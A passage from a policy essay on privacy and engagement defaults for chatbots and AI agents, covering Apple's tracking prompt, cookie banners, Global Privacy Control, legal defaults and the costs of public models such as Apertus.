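**Prompts that prolong a chat** differ from the other defaults because there may be no setting to change. A user can ask a chatbot to stop suggesting further questions, but only if they think of it. A rule could require chatbots to have an off switch for these suggestions and companion apps to turn them off by default.

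### Apple's tracking prompt and cookie banners

In April 2021, Apple began to require every iPhone app to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could read an advertising identifier on the phone unless the owner had found the setting that blocked it. Now an app can't read it unless the owner taps "Allow". Most owners have not allowed it, and Meta, which owns Facebook, said the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

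Researchers at Oxford compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple added the prompt and found that some tracking continued by other methods. Apple also sells advertising, so it may have gained from a rule that hurt its rivals. In 2025, the French competition authority fined it €150 million for how it introduced the prompt. Still, the prompt alone reversed the default for the identifier itself.

European law also protects people who do nothing, because websites generally need consent before they set tracking cookies. But each website designs its own consent banner, and many earn more when visitors click "Accept". Studies cited by Lawenda found that most of the notices supplied by consent-management companies didn't meet minimal legal requirements, and that some recorded consent before the visitor had chosen. Because the banner often covers the page, doing nothing isn't practical, and people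 click whatever removes it fastest.

Apple succeeded because it controlled the phone, wrote the same question for every app and blocked the identifier itself. With cookie banners, the companies that wanted a "yes" designed the question. An AI developer that must ask permission to train on chats will also be tempted to design the question to get a "yes", so a rule should set the wording and require "no" to take as few clicks as "yes".

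A single signal from the browser or phone would spare people from giving every company their privacy choices separately. An earlier attempt, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. With its successor, Global Privacy Control, visitors can tell websites not to sell or share their data. California law requires businesses to obey this signal and will require every browser to include it from 2027.

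Kochar and colleagues adapted this signal for AI agents, which may pass a user's data to several other companies during one task. In one prototype, a user asked for a five-day itinerary for Japan. With the signal on, the system produced the same itinerary but kept nothing about the trip after the conversation. In another prototype, an agent researched a phone. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed, so a useful signal has to bind the provider as well.

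### When the law sets the default

Chater and Loewenstein class automatic enrolment in a pension as an individual-level measure because it steers employees within the existing pension system. This is fair when an employer chooses it voluntarily. But a 2022 American law requires most new workplace savings plans to enrol employees automatically, as NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* explains. Employees get the same nudge, but employers covered by the law can no longer make non-enrolment the default, so the measure is individual-level for employees and system-level for employers.

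Whether a better default is voluntary or required by law matters most when a company profits from the harmful one. If one developer voluntarily stops training on chats, it gives up data that its rivals still collect, and it may change its mind, as Anthropic did. A legal default removes both problems. But it doesn't guarantee a large effect, as the small long-run rise in American saving shows. The Swiss tariff also moved customers without adding any wind turbines. Similarly, a default on chats wouldn't stop a developer from buying other people's data to replace the chats it loses.

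A law on AI defaults should settle at least four points:

1. **The starting position.** The law should state what happens to a user who never opens the settings, including people who already have accounts.
2. **The cost of leaving.** Switching should take the same effort in both directions, and companies shouldn't withdraw unrelated features from people who choose privacy.
3. **Updates.** A new version shouldn't reset anyone's choices. One person quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, kept a dated record because privacy settings reverted after every major update.
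4. **Evidence.** Companies should report how many people have each setting and how often they ask users to change it, so that inspectors can see whether the default survives.

A default suits a choice where most people want the same thing and the rest can easily change the setting. Where people's wishes vary, it is better to ask them when they open an account. Where the harm falls on somebody else, users shouldn't be able to turn off the protection. For example, no setting should let a user permit an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers.

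### Community and public alternatives

Safer settings still leave people dependent on a few large companies. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, Dash asks for tools owned by the people instead of by billionaires. He wants these tools to treat the environment and people's data responsibly and be accountable to the communities that use them. He says people are already building such alternatives and that critics only need to offer them. But he gives no figures for what they would cost or how well they would work.

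Switzerland's public model, Apertus, gives some idea of what a public alternative could look like. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the model, the code and the methods they used to prepare the training data, so outsiders can check how they built it. They also excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if it was collected before the opt-out.

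Honouring opt-outs doesn't exclude much data yet. Lawenda found them on 0.7% to 3.8% of the sites listed in each country. But popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, so developers of a public model may lose some of the best sources unless they pay for them.

**Computing.** The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text came to about 15 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the computing required:

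6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training compute is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, it would cost $11 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts. A country can afford this, but a neighbourhood cooperative could more realistically adapt a free model and run it under its own rules.

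Running a popular chatbot soon costs more than training a model of this size. Ten million people who each send 20 prompts a day would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $4.4 million. If electricity is a tenth of the total cost, the service would cost $44 million a year, or $4.40 per user. A heavy user of agents, such as Hausfather, would cost about $1,100 a year on the same assumptions. A public body could therefore offer a free chatbot much more easily than free agents, and it would need funding every year rather than a single grant.

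**Quality.** When it was released, Apertus was roughly as good as Meta's free models from the year before, and well behind the best commercial chatbots. That may be enough to summarise a letter or translate a form, particularly since its developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, but it isn't enough for a programmer who depends on a leading agent. People may well refuse a tool that does their work worse, even if Dash is right that nobody would refuse better tools and a community of creators.

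Public money also doesn't make a tool community-owned. Anyone can inspect Apertus, but its users don't elect the people who run it or decide what it should do next. To meet Dash's standard, a service would need something like a board its users could vote out, a published budget and a way to appeal decisions. Public ownership doesn't reduce the electricity each prompt needs either, although a public operator may be more willing to buy clean power and publish its energy figures.

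Few people will use even a good alternative if they have to look for it. Schools, libraries and government offices can make it the default on their computers and still allow other tools for work that needs them. An office could first try this with a random half of its staff for six months and record how many switch back to a commercial chatbot, how long their work takes and how many errors they make.
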